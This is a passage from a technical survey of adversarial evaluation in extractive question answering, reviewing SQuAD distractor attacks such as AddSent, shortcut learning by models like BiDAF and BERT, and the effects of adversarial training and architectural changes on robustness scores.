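| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

On the Children's Book Test, the system predicted missing verbs better without the story than with it. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks, passage-only systems exceeded 50 percent on 14. Systems given only the question or only the passage did much worse on SQuAD, which Kaushik and Lipton call unusually well designed. The comparison slightly favors SQuAD, because Who-did-What has only 3.5 candidate answers on average, so a blind guess is often right, while a SQuAD system must find one span among thousands. Still, SQuAD clearly requires both the question and the passage. Word matching also requires both, so withholding one of them can't show whether a system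 relies on it.

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) tested BiDAF on shortened questions. BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 with full questions, which average about 12 words. It scored 44.6 with only the first four words, 25.0 with the first two and 14.9 with the first one. The opening words often indicate the answer type and sometimes include a keyword, but a large part of BiDAF's score depended on the rest of the question.

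Grammar seems to matter less than vocabulary. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019), a stronger baseline scored about 91.5 F1 on SQuAD with the full text and 80.7 with only the content words. It lost half a point or less without logical words or without pronouns. These results indicate what the questions require, but not how the baseline answers them when the text is intact, because a system that understands negation would also lose nothing if the questions never depended on it.

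### Easy and hard questions

Sugawara's group also looked for the sentence in each passage that shared the most words with the question, ignoring very common words and differences in inflection. For 76.3 percent of SQuAD questions, that sentence contained the correct answer. SQuAD passages have about five sentences, so a randomly chosen sentence would contain it far less often.

BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on these questions and 66.4 on the others. The gap supports the shortcut explanation, but 66.4 is too high for a system that only counts shared words. BiDAF must also have been using something else, perhaps the answer type or the closeness of particular words.

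To isolate harder questions, the researchers kept those where the answer was outside the most similar sentence and BiDAF got no credit from the question's first two words. BiDAF scored 45.2 on this hard subset, which made up 15.7 percent of the questions. That score needs some caution because the second condition selects questions partly by BiDAF's failures, and the published numbers aren't quite consistent. If all questions with answers outside the most similar sentence average 66.4, the ones not in the hard subset would have to average 108, above the maximum score of 100.

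The researchers then read 30 questions from each subset without knowing which subset they came from. They judged that word matching was enough for 59 percent of the valid easy questions and 22 percent of the valid hard ones, and that background knowledge was necessary for 23 and 48 percent, respectively. Only one plausible answer appeared in the passage for 23 percent of the easy questions and 10 percent of the hard ones, compared with 7 and 3 percent in the AddSent data. The samples are small, but the lower shares in AddSent are what one would expect if distractors work by adding a second candidate answer.

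### Why training favours the shortcut

Even if a shortcut works on most questions, a system won't necessarily learn it, because comprehension would work on those questions too. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, using pairs of SQuAD questions that differed as little as possible.

One of the two datasets used "who", "when" and "where" questions paraphrased by translating them into German, then Chinese, then back into English. The challenging version kept the full passage, with several names or dates that fit the question word. The shortcut version left out the sentences containing the rival candidates, so a system could answer "When did Luther graduate?" by picking the only date, without connecting "graduate" to "received his master's degree".

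BiDAF was trained on mixtures of the two versions, always with 6,306 questions in total. Trained only on challenging questions, it scored 69 F1 on challenging test questions. When 90 percent of the training questions were shortcut questions, it scored 55. Its score on shortcut test questions stayed fairly steady, so the drop would barely show in the score on a test set made mostly of shortcut questions. BERT, a model pretrained on large amounts of general text, showed the same trend.

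Shortcut questions were also easier to learn. BERT reached 90 percent F1 on its training questions after 250 steps when the questions allowed the shortcut and after 350 when they didn't. In another test, the researchers masked part of BERT's last layer. The model needed 96 of the layer's units to reach 91 percent on shortcut questions and 384 units to reach the same score on challenging ones.

Lai and colleagues suggest that models learn whatever is easiest first, and that once the shortcut answers most of the training questions, the few remaining errors do little to make the model learn anything harder. In their experiments, the gap in scores between shortcut and challenging questions widened early in training. It later narrowed slightly when only 10 percent of the training questions allowed the shortcut (from 27 points to 24 for BiDAF), but stayed wide when 90 percent did.

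A simpler explanation for part of the fall from 69 to 55 is that BiDAF has fewer challenging questions from which to learn the harder skill. At 90 percent shortcuts, only a tenth of them remain, about 630. Training on those 630 alone would separate this effect from the harm done by shortcut questions.

### An illustration with two routes to an answer

A small model with invented numbers shows how shortcuts could separate the two scores. Suppose a system answers each question by one of two routes. The matching route is right on 85 percent of normal passages and 0 percent of passages with a distractor. The comprehension route is right on 80 percent of both. If the system uses comprehension for a share $c$ of questions, its scores are

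$$\text{standard} = 85(1-c) + 80c = 85 - 5c$$

$$\text{adversarial} = 0(1-c) + 80c = 80c$$

The last column below shows the standard score after an improvement that makes the matching route right on 90 percent of normal passages.

| Share answered by comprehension | Standard score | Adversarial score | Standard score with better matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 83.75 | 20 | 87.5 |
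| 0.5 | 82.5 | 40 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 81.25 | 60 | 82.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The standard score varies by 5 points, while the adversarial score ranges from 0 to 80. Better matching raises the standard score of every system that uses matching but does not change any adversarial score. A team at $c = 0.25$ that wants to climb the leaderboard should therefore improve its matching, which adds 3.75 points to its standard score. Doubling its use of comprehension would raise its adversarial score by 20 points but lower its standard score by 1.25.

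In this model, the relationship between the two scores depends on how the systems differ. If they differ only in $c$, the correlation is perfectly negative. If they differ only in how well they match words, the adversarial score is constant. The correlation is positive if stronger systems also comprehend more accurately or more often, which may be the case across a wide range of systems.

Real systems probably don't use word matching and comprehension as two separate methods, and matching can still find some correct answers when a distractor is present. Logistic regression, which is not generally thought to comprehend text, still scored 23.2 F1 under AddSent, though part of that score came from passages that never received a distractor.

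In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured how much popular SQuAD-trained models from several families rely on five known shortcuts. For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and computed the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second. Models with higher SQuAD scores tended to rely less on shortcuts (Kendall's τ = 0.70). The correlation was much weaker for scores on Natural Questions, a dataset of a different origin (τ = 0.09).

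The in-distribution score therefore gives some information about shortcuts, at least for a varied set of models. Part of the agreement may be arithmetic, since both measures use the same questions and a model that gets nearly everything right can only have a small gap. The agreement also varied by shortcut, from 0.81 for choosing answers close to question words to 0.22 for relying on the number of shared words.

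### Other possible causes of the drop

Distractors also make passages longer and stranger, and AddSent always puts them last. Any of these could lower scores without word matching being involved.

Passage length is the easiest alternative explanation to dismiss, since passages in the AddSent data average 163 words and punctuation marks, against 150 in SQuAD, by Sugawara and colleagues' count. AddAny and AddCommon are a better comparison because they differ mainly in whether they can use words from the question. AddAny can, and it lowers the mean score of the four BiDAF and Match-LSTM systems by 39 points more than AddCommon does. This is among the best evidence that the systems rely on matching words, although AddAny also has a somewhat larger pool of words to try.

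But AddCommon still lowers the four systems' scores by about 30 points. Unfamiliar text may confuse them, or the search may find quirks specific to each system. Adding an ordinary sentence from an unrelated article, without any search, would be a useful control, but Jia and Liang don't report one. The attribution experiments in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* provide some of the missing evidence, since an irrelevant sentence often had no effect until it contained a word that the system relied on.

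The position of the distractors seems to matter little for a system trained on ordinary SQuAD. Jia and Liang trained a new copy of BiDAF, which scored 34.8 F1 with distractors at the end of the passage and 34.3 with distractors at the beginning and a different set of fake answers. The effects of the two changes could have cancelled out, but that is unlikely.

Sugawara's group ran a more direct test by deleting everything in the passage except the sentence most similar to the question. They looked only at questions where that sentence contained the answer. The deletion raised BiDAF's score from 80.6 to 82.8 on SQuAD and from 58.2 to 81.1 on the AddSent data. Evidently, BiDAF could still answer from the right sentence, and the surrounding text caused its lower score on AddSent.

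The same numbers count against the simplest shortcut explanation, that models pick the sentence sharing the most words with the question. On all these questions, the correct sentence shares at least as many words with the question as the distractor does, yet BiDAF scored only 58.2 with the distractor present. BiDAF must weigh some words more heavily than others, or give weight to their arrangement.

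Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, connected the weakness to particular words. They studied RoBERTa, a pretrained model that scored 92.2 F1 on SQuAD and 68.0 on its adversarial version. They estimated how much the names and numbers in a question contributed to the model's answer on the original passage, and from that alone predicted whether the model would resist every distractor for the question. Their predictions were right for 70 percent of 276 questions, compared with 58 percent when using the model's confidence and 52 percent when always guessing the more common outcome. They chose the cutoff that worked best on those same questions, so 70 percent somewhat overstates the method's accuracy.

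*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) trained a question-answering model alongside a simple one that chose sentences by word overlap, so that learning overlap would do less to reduce the main model's training loss. This improved results on adversarial SQuAD, especially when the simple model ignored pronouns and numbers, a choice that suited how AddSent builds its distractors. The result is good evidence that overlap causes errors on this test, but weaker evidence that the method improves reading comprehension in general.

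### What a failure says about comprehension

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) concludes from failures like these that vulnerable models "lack human-level understanding of language". Human performance supports this view. People lose only 3.4 points under AddOneSent, without any practice on distractors, because noticing that a sentence is about NBC rather than ABC is part of ordinary reading.

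Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, point out that there are at least two possible reasons for a low score on a difficult test. The test may involve something that current models can't capture, or it may exploit a blind spot in their training data. To try to tell these apart, they train a model briefly on a few examples from the difficult test. If its score on that test recovers and its score on the original test holds, the training data probably caused the low score.

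*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) reports a more mixed result for Adversarial SQuAD, where the model improved on the adversarial questions but got worse on the original ones. The model may have learned peculiarities of the distractors, a possibility that *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also discusses.

Other evidence also supports the blind-spot interpretation. A system trained only on SQuAD rarely encounters a sentence that nearly repeats the question but is about someone else, whereas people have encountered such sentences all their lives. When Lai's group trained BiDAF only on paraphrased questions with rival candidate answers, it learned to handle many of them. The comparison with people therefore shows that these systems lacked an ability that people have, but it does not show that their architecture prevented them from acquiring it.

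A single failure supports a narrower conclusion. If a sentence about NBC makes a system change its correct answer to the question about ABC, that answer can't have depended firmly on the network's name. This undermines the inference from a high SQuAD score to careful reading, but it doesn't show that the system ignores grammar, or that it would fail on a passage where the rival candidate was less similar. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues for similar caution when reporting how language systems fail.

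Shared words still affect newer models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even models trained to judge similarity of meaning struggle when two sentences share most of their words but differ in an attribute or relation. The experiment didn't involve question answering, but the difference between NBC and ABC is similar to the ones it tested.

Large language models can also answer from memory, a third way that the illustration leaves out. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activity to detect whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. When either was enough, the models used the passage 87 percent of the time. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identified a component that points to the answer's location in the passage. It still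 pointed there strongly when the model answered from memory, so a model can locate the relevant words without using them. An answer from memory may stay correct when a distractor is added to the passage, but it isn't evidence that the model understood the passage.

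## Training on distractor sentences

If distractors mislead models because SQuAD contains few sentences like them, adding such sentences to the training data should help. Jia and Liang tried this in 2017. It appeared to work, but the improvement did not hold when they changed two details of the attack.

### BiDAF retrained on AddSent

Jia and Liang ran only the automatic steps of AddSent on the training set, because the full procedure would have required crowdworkers to repair a sentence for nearly every question. This gave one unrepaired distractor per training question. They trained one copy of BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples, and another on the original examples alone.

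| Training data | Original | AddSent | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| SQuAD + distractors | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

On AddSent, the added training data recovered 87 percent of the lost F1 and lowered F1 on the original passages by less than a point. AddSentMod is the same attack, except that it puts the distractor at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. Neither change should matter to a reader, but the retrained model gained only 4.9 points on this version.

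Jia and Liang conclude that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. Both cues worked in every altered training example, because the distractor always came last and its answer always came from a list of 26.

BiDAF probably learned a slightly more selective rule than ignoring the final sentence of every passage. SQuAD passages have about five sentences, so if the answers are spread evenly across them, always ignoring the final one would lose around a fifth of the answers on the original passages. The model may have learned to ignore a final sentence only when it had another sign of AddSent, such as a familiar fake answer.

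### Varying the position and the fake answer

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and the fake answers, so its results don't show which one BiDAF relied on more. Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the two in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* and tried to remove both cues from the training data. Their algorithm, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage and draws the fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the same type as the correct answer.

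The model was a stronger version of BiDAF with an added self-attention layer and ELMo, a set of pretrained word representations. In January 2018, it ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard. Altered examples made up 20 percent of the training data. The table gives F1 on the original questions and on four versions of AddSent. Each AddSent score uses the worst result for every question.

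| Training data | Original | Distractor at end (AddSent) | At start | At random | At start, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD + AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD + AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The middle row shows that position was the more important cue. Moving the distractor from the end to the start lowers the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowers it by another 5.1. When the distractor is at a random position, 77 percent of this model's errors are answers taken from the distractor. The AddSentDiverse-trained model scores about the same on all four versions.

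Wang and Bansal also varied only the position of the distractors in AddSentDiverse. A model trained with distractors at the start of the passage scored 79.8 when the test distractors were also at the start and 60.2 when they were at the end. Training with distractors in the middle gave about 74.5 on both tests, and training with them in random positions gave 77.4 on the first test and 76.3 on the second.

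They also predicted the effect of other placements from the simple assumption that the network learns where distractors usually appear, counting sentences from both ends of the passage. If training always inserts the distractor as the sixth sentence, it will often be at or near the end, so the model should resist distractors at the end much better than ones at the start. It scored 77.7 with distractors at the end and 64.4 with them at the start. Inserting the distractor as the third sentence should give a smaller difference in the same direction, and the scores were 75.5 and 72.8. These two correct predictions are good evidence that the models were tracking position.

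The three models in the table have original scores within 1.2 points of one another, but their AddSentMod scores range from 42 to 77, and the models with higher original scores have lower AddSentMod scores. The line fitted to Jia and Liang's sixteen systems predicts an AddSent score of about 41 for a model with an original score of 83.5. The AddSentDiverse-trained model gets 77, for an effective robustness of +36, compared with +15.9 for BERT Ensemble, the highest of the later systems. This comparison favors the AddSentDiverse-trained model, because the line was fitted to systems that had not trained on distractors.

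AddSentDiverse still always adds just one sentence, built from the question by AddSent's method. Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, varied other features of the attack, including the number of distractors. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 81.2 F1 without distractors, 65.5 with one, 45.3 with two and 43.5 with three. The number of distractors therefore matters a lot, but this model wasn't trained on any, so we can't tell from these scores whether training with one would protect against two.

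Maharana and Bansal found that training on an equal mix of their alterations made the model more robust to them but lowered its original score. They then used an automatic search to choose how often to use each alteration, based on F1 on development questions. The tuned mixes raised scores by up to 2 percent on the original kind of question and up to 5 percent on other English datasets. For the other datasets, the search used a small set of development questions from the target dataset, so those gains required some knowledge of the data the model would be tested on.

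### Marking synonyms and antonyms

Antonyms often appear in similar contexts, so word representations like GloVe and ELMo tend to place them close together. A model that uses these representations may therefore have difficulty distinguishing "domestic" from "foreign", whatever data it is trained on. To help with this, Wang and Bansal added two inputs for each word in the question and the passage. The first indicates whether the other text contains a synonym of the word, according to WordNet, and the second indicates whether it contains an antonym.

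| Training | Marks | Original | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 84.7 | 42.5 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 84.6 | 44.6 |
| SQuAD + AddSentDiverse | No | 83.5 | 77.0 |
| SQuAD + AddSentDiverse | Yes | 84.5 | 78.9 |

In Wang and Bansal's results, the marks add about 2 points on AddSent with or without adversarial training, which doesn't really support their claim that the marks improve robustness only in combination with it. The combination mainly helps on the original questions, where it recovers almost all the performance lost through adversarial training.

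The gain on AddSent may also be specific to this attack. AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet, which leaves traces in the distractors that a model could learn to recognize. Distractors with contrasting words chosen by hand would have fewer such traces.

Distractors caused a minority of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent. In 46 errors, the model took its answer from the distractor, while 88 were on questions it had already got wrong without one. Many of those 46 distractors had a changed name, which the marks don't cover, and some were malformed and did answer the question.

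### Fine-tuning on a few examples as a diagnosis

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu and colleagues used brief training of this kind to find out why a test is hard. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **The gap closes and the original score holds.** The original training data lacked variety, and the model could handle the difficult examples once it had seen some.
- **Neither score changes much.** The model has a weakness that exposure to these examples doesn't fix.
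- **The original score falls.** The new examples pull the model towards patterns that conflict with the original data.

Most of their tests involved language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the words "and true is true" to a sentence lowered the accuracy of a model called ESIM, but training it on 100 such examples closed over 90 percent of the gap without lowering its original score. Misspelled words produced the second outcome.

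Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 Adversarial SQuAD examples closed more than 60 percent of the gap between its original and adversarial scores, but its score on the original test set fell by 7 percent. QANet, which has a different architecture, showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues suspect that both models exploited the distractor's position at the end of the passage.

Part of that fall probably comes from the training procedure. Jia and Liang mixed distractors with the original data and lost only 0.7 points, and Wang and Bansal lost about 1. Liu and colleagues continued training on the new examples alone, which gives a network more chance to forget the old ones. They also report the learning rate that did best on the adversarial test, which may favour runs that lost more accuracy on the original. The third outcome is therefore weaker evidence of a real conflict between SQuAD and its adversarial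 version than it first appears.

A model can also close the gap without learning the skill being tested. On a language-inference test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed ESIM's whole gap, though a model can hardly learn arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based on whether "more than" or "less than" appears, correctly answer 82 percent of that test.

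*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) followed this up with BERT and new sentences about quantities. After 10,000 examples BERT seemed to have learned the skill, which by the original diagnosis would mean that it had failed earlier because of a gap in the training data. But when Rozen and colleagues trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70 percent even after 20,000 examples. They conclude that BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers. As with AddSentMod, though on a different task, the model generalised poorly to examples that differed from those it was trained on.

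*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) ran a similar check on SQuAD by fine-tuning a small version of the pretrained model ELECTRA and then shuffling the sentences of each passage. The paper compared random examples with the most "ambiguous" ones, on which the model's F1 varied most from one round of training to the next.

| Fine-tuning examples | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddOneSent, shuffled | TriviaQA |
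|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 at random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

About half of the gain remains when the sentences are shuffled, which suggests that position explains much of the rest. But shuffling also separates pronouns from the names they refer to, which could make passages harder. More seriously, the paper doesn't describe keeping the fine-tuning examples out of the test. The model may have seen up to 700 of the 1,787 test examples in training, so some of the gain may come from memorization. The drop on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, provides no evidence that the model had become better at reading in general.

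### Training with questions that have no answer

Jia's thesis attributes the weakness partly to the fact that every SQuAD question has an answer in its passage. SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to resemble answerable ones, so a model has to notice when a sentence that closely matches the question doesn't answer it. One might expect a model trained on these questions to reject distractors as well.

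*The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2023) tests this with BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a BERT variant designed to predict spans of text. It uses an attack similar to AddOneSent, on answerable questions only. The scores below are averages over the three models.

| Training data | Original | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
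| SQuAD 1.1 | 90.5 | 67.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.0 | 57.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer | 90.4 | 73.5 |

After training on SQuAD 1.1, RoBERTa changed from a correct to an incorrect answer on 24.5 percent of questions. After training on SQuAD 2.0, it lost the correct answer on 28.5 percent of questions, but in most of these cases it declared the question unanswerable (20.5 percent) rather than giving an incorrect answer (8.0 percent).

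Tran and colleagues therefore blocked the "unanswerable" response and took each model's best remaining answer, which put the SQuAD 2.0 models about 6 points ahead under attack. This advantage is hard to use because it requires knowing in advance that every question has an answer, and in that case there is little reason to train a model to abstain.

Their next attack shows that the training had introduced a new shortcut. The attack adds a distractor that rewrites the question as a statement, with a fake answer and "not" before an adjective. For a question about which choice "is typically left independent", the distractor says that the base64 choice "is typically left not independent". The SQuAD 2.0 models lost almost 60 F1 points, most often by labeling the question unanswerable. They apparently based these labels on only the sentence that best matched the question, even though the real answer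 was elsewhere in the passage.

A year later, Tran and Kretchmar proposed two changes to training. The standard method treats "no answer" as a span at a marker at the start of the input. Their new loss function instead trains the model to give every span a negative score when there is no answer. They also added a second answer to about 20 percent of the answerable questions. To find one, they paired each question with ten unrelated passages and took the models' most common answer, provided it differed from the true one. They used ChatGPT to turn this answer into a statement and inserted the statement at a random point in the original passage. They then counted both answers as correct.

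| Training on SQuAD 2.0 | Original | AddOneSent | Negation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| New loss | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

All of the improvement under attack comes from the second answers, since the new loss alone slightly lowers the scores. Tran and Kretchmar report that the average drop fell from 40.7 to 13.2 points overall. About 5 points of that reduction come from the model's lower starting score on answerable questions, but it did better on unanswerable ones.

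Training rewards the model for using the inserted sentence, which counts as correct. The method still works because the original answer also counts as correct, so the model has to keep giving that answer a high score when another sentence matches the question closely. On SQuAD 2.0, the model also learns that two conflicting candidates don't make a question unanswerable. Models always answer on SQuAD 1.1, so this second effect can't occur there, and the gain under AddOneSent was smaller, from 66.7 to 73.8. The original score stayed almost the same.

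### Two results from 2026

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, a course project at the University of Texas at Austin, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report eliminating nearly all of the drop in accuracy caused by AddSent. They fine-tuned a larger ELECTRA model on a mix of 80 percent SQuAD and 20 percent AddSent examples, which raised its exact match score from 68.9 to 88.4 on AddSent and from 85.5 to 90.0 on SQuAD. Adding a training loss that ranked the correct answer above other names or dates of the same type raised the scores to 89.9 and 90.7. With the small ELECTRA, the 80–20 mix raised the AddSent score from 54.0 to 66.6 but lowered the SQuAD score from 78.2 to 62.9, so they conclude that larger models avoid the trade-off.

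These numbers deserve little weight. The AddSent questions come from SQuAD's development set, and the released file has several versions of many of them. The project doesn't describe a split that keeps a question's versions together or keeps the AddSent training questions out of the SQuAD test. It also lists 10,570 SQuAD examples in one training mix, which is exactly the size of the development set. If those are the same questions, the larger model was trained on the answers to its SQuAD test. The error analysis is also inconsistent, with 2,089 failures in one place and 200 in another.

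Another problem with the project's advice to prefer larger models over more varied data is that its test used only one attack, AddSent. Adding paraphrases, swapped names, negations and misleading numbers to the training mix lowered the larger model's AddSent score from 88.4 to 86.1. Judged on AddSent alone, training on AddSentDiverse would also look like a mistake, because it scored 2.6 points lower than training on plain AddSent. But it scored 30 points higher on AddSentMod.

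Training a current reasoning model on the kind of distractor used in the test does not always help. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on data with irrelevant and misleading text, using the same procedure to generate the misleading text for training and testing. They tested the models on eleven datasets, only some of which involve reading passages. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score in five of six comparisons, which they attribute to forgetting. With misleading text, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 24.6 to 16.7. With reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the score was 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the useful text raised it to 33.4.

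### How much of a recovered score carries over

One way to interpret a recovered score is to compare it with the gain on a changed version of the same attack. The table compares the two for the experiments that measured both. The changed version is AddSentMod in the first three rows and shuffled passages in the last two.

| Model and training | Gain on known attack | Gain on changed version | Share carried over |
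|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, AddSent | 35.6 | 4.9 | 14% |
| BiDAF with ELMo, AddSent | 37.1 | 4.9 | 13% |
| BiDAF with ELMo, AddSentDiverse | 34.5 | 35.1 | 102% |
| Small ELECTRA, 700 random examples | 10.3 | 4.9 | 47% |
| Small ELECTRA, 500 ambiguous examples | 12.4 | 7.0 | 56% |

A large gain on the known attack rules out the explanation that the model originally failed because its architecture can't be trained to resist such distractors at all. The gain doesn't show what the model learned, because a model that avoids AddSent's patterns can get the same score as one that checks names and dates. The 102 percent for AddSentDiverse is better evidence, but AddSentMod's positions and fake answers fall within the range covered by AddSentDiverse training. A third type of distractor, or one written without AddSent's rules, would be a harder test.

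Training data that doesn't copy the attack produced smaller gains. Unanswerable questions added about 6 points when models had to answer, and second answers added about 7 on SQuAD 1.1. Each of these points is better evidence of general robustness than a point of the 35 gained by training on AddSent, because the models couldn't learn that attack's fake answers or its placement of the distractor at the end.

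## Changing the architecture and adding pretraining

Other researchers kept the training questions unchanged and tried to make the model itself harder to distract. They had some encouragement from Jia and Liang's results, in which Mnemonic Reader scored about 6 points higher on AddSent than the next best of the sixteen systems, although several others beat it on the original passages.

### Mnemonic Reader and self-alignment

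BiDAF and similar systems compare the words in the passage with those in the question. Mnemonic Reader also has a self-alignment layer, which compares each word of the passage with the rest of the passage. If one sentence names ABC and a later one mentions only "the network", a model that connects the two can match the later sentence to a question about ABC. Jia and Liang hypothesized that self-alignment helps the model find all the evidence for the correct answer, making it more confident in that answer than in the fake one. They did not test a copy of Mnemonic Reader without the layer.

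Hu, Peng and colleagues didn't test how self-alignment affects adversarial accuracy either. *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017), a later version of their paper, reports 58.5 F1 on AddSent and 67.0 on AddOneSent, about 12 and 11 points more than the original model. But the new model differed in several ways: it could use earlier comparisons to refine later ones, its training included a reinforcement-learning stage that rewarded answers overlapping with the correct one, and its inputs included ELMo's pretrained word representations. Hu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the model one at a time, but measured the effect only on ordinary SQuAD questions. They never removed self-alignment entirely, though they did use two alignment blocks instead of three, which lowered F1 by 0.2.

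The BiDAF variant that Wang and Bansal used gives some reason for doubt. It has a self-attention layer that does much the same job as self-alignment, but before any training on distractors, it scored about 4 points lower on AddSent than the original Mnemonic Reader, despite scoring 6 points higher on SQuAD.

### Four designs and their baselines

The table compares the F1 score of each of four later designs with that of the same model without the new part. Scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the papers averaged them differently.

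| Design and baseline | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence selector, with DCN+ | 83.1 → 79.2 | 52.6 → 59.7 | 63.5 → 67.5 |
| Sentence selector, with S-Reader | 79.9 → 78.7 | 57.7 → 58.5 | 66.5 → 66.5 |
| WordNet links, with a recurrent reader | 80.7 → 84.9 | 52.3 → 60.1 | 63.2 → 72.3 |
| Mutual-information objective, with BERT-base | 88.5 → 88.6 | 51.0 → 54.5 | 63.4 → 64.9 |
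| Sub-part alignment, with BERT-base | 87.8 → 84.7 | 61.8 → 65.8 | 70.4 → 72.8 |

#### Reading one sentence

Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, read 50 SQuAD questions and found that 90 percent could be answered from one sentence of the passage. They therefore trained a selector to score each sentence separately on whether it was enough to answer the question. On the adversarial tests, they gave only the highest-scoring sentence to the reading model, which was either DCN+, one of the strongest at the time, or the simpler S-Reader.

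Min and colleagues' AddSent scores look surprisingly high. S-Reader gets 57.7 without the selector, while RaSoR, which is about as strong on SQuAD, got 39.5 in Jia and Liang's test. The averaging probably explains the gap. A simple average over every entry in the released files gives the unaltered passages too much weight and, unlike Jia and Liang's scoring, doesn't select the worst distractor. If Min and colleagues averaged this way, S-Reader's score on altered passages alone would be 49.0 from the AddSent file and 49.5 from the AddOneSent file. These two scores should be about equal, since both files contain the same kind of distractor. For DCN+, the same calculation gives scores that agree about as closely.

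On altered passages alone, the selector raises DCN+'s score from about 40 to 52 and S-Reader's from about 49 to 51. The two readers score nearly the same because they now read the same sentence, and whether they can answer depends mostly on which sentence the selector chooses. When Min and colleagues gave them the sentence containing the correct answer, both scored above 82 on the adversarial files. The selector chooses the right sentence for 91 percent of ordinary SQuAD questions, but a distractor can cause it to choose the wrong one.

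The two baselines are also relevant to the self-alignment hypothesis. Hu and colleagues count two self-alignment layers in DCN+, while S-Reader only compares the passage with the question. DCN+ scores 3 points higher on SQuAD but about 9 points lower on altered passages. Self-alignment evidently doesn't guarantee robustness, though the two readers also differ in other ways.

#### Links between related words

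Wang and Jiang (2018), in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, used WordNet to give their reading-comprehension model information about which words are related. Their program follows chains of up to three relations, such as "is a kind of" or "is part of", and records which passage words each word connects to. For example, it links "help" in a question to "facilitate" in the passage, and "borough" to "Brooklyn".

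When the reader compares the question with the passage, it uses these links to add information from linked words to each word's representation. When it compares the passage with itself, it compares each word only with linked words, because Wang and Jiang think that comparing every word with every other is distracting. Jia and Liang gave nearly the opposite explanation for Mnemonic Reader's strength, which they attributed to wide comparisons across the passage.

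Replacing both parts with standard attention lowered F1 by 4.2 points on SQuAD, 7.8 on AddSent and 9.1 on AddOneSent. Across the 2017 systems and their successors, excluding logistic regression, a 4.2-point gain on SQuAD corresponded to a gain of about 5.7 on AddSent. The links therefore seem to add about 2 points on AddSent beyond what the higher SQuAD score would predict. With only 20 to 80 percent of the training questions, the reader still did much better under attack than two competing systems, so the links may replace some of what a model otherwise learns from examples.

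Without the links, the reader still scores 52.3 on AddSent, about 13 points above the line fitted to Jia and Liang's sixteen systems. Most of its advantage over those systems must therefore come from another part of the design or from a difference in how Wang and Jiang scored it.

#### A second training objective

*QAInfomax* (Yeh and Chen, 2019) keeps the architecture of BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, but adds a training objective. In ordinary training, a model has little more to learn from a question once it can answer it by matching words. The added objective therefore encourages the model's representation of the answer to carry information about the surrounding text.

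During training, a small classifier $g$ receives pairs of word representations and estimates the probability that both come from the same example. In its basic form, the objective is to maximise

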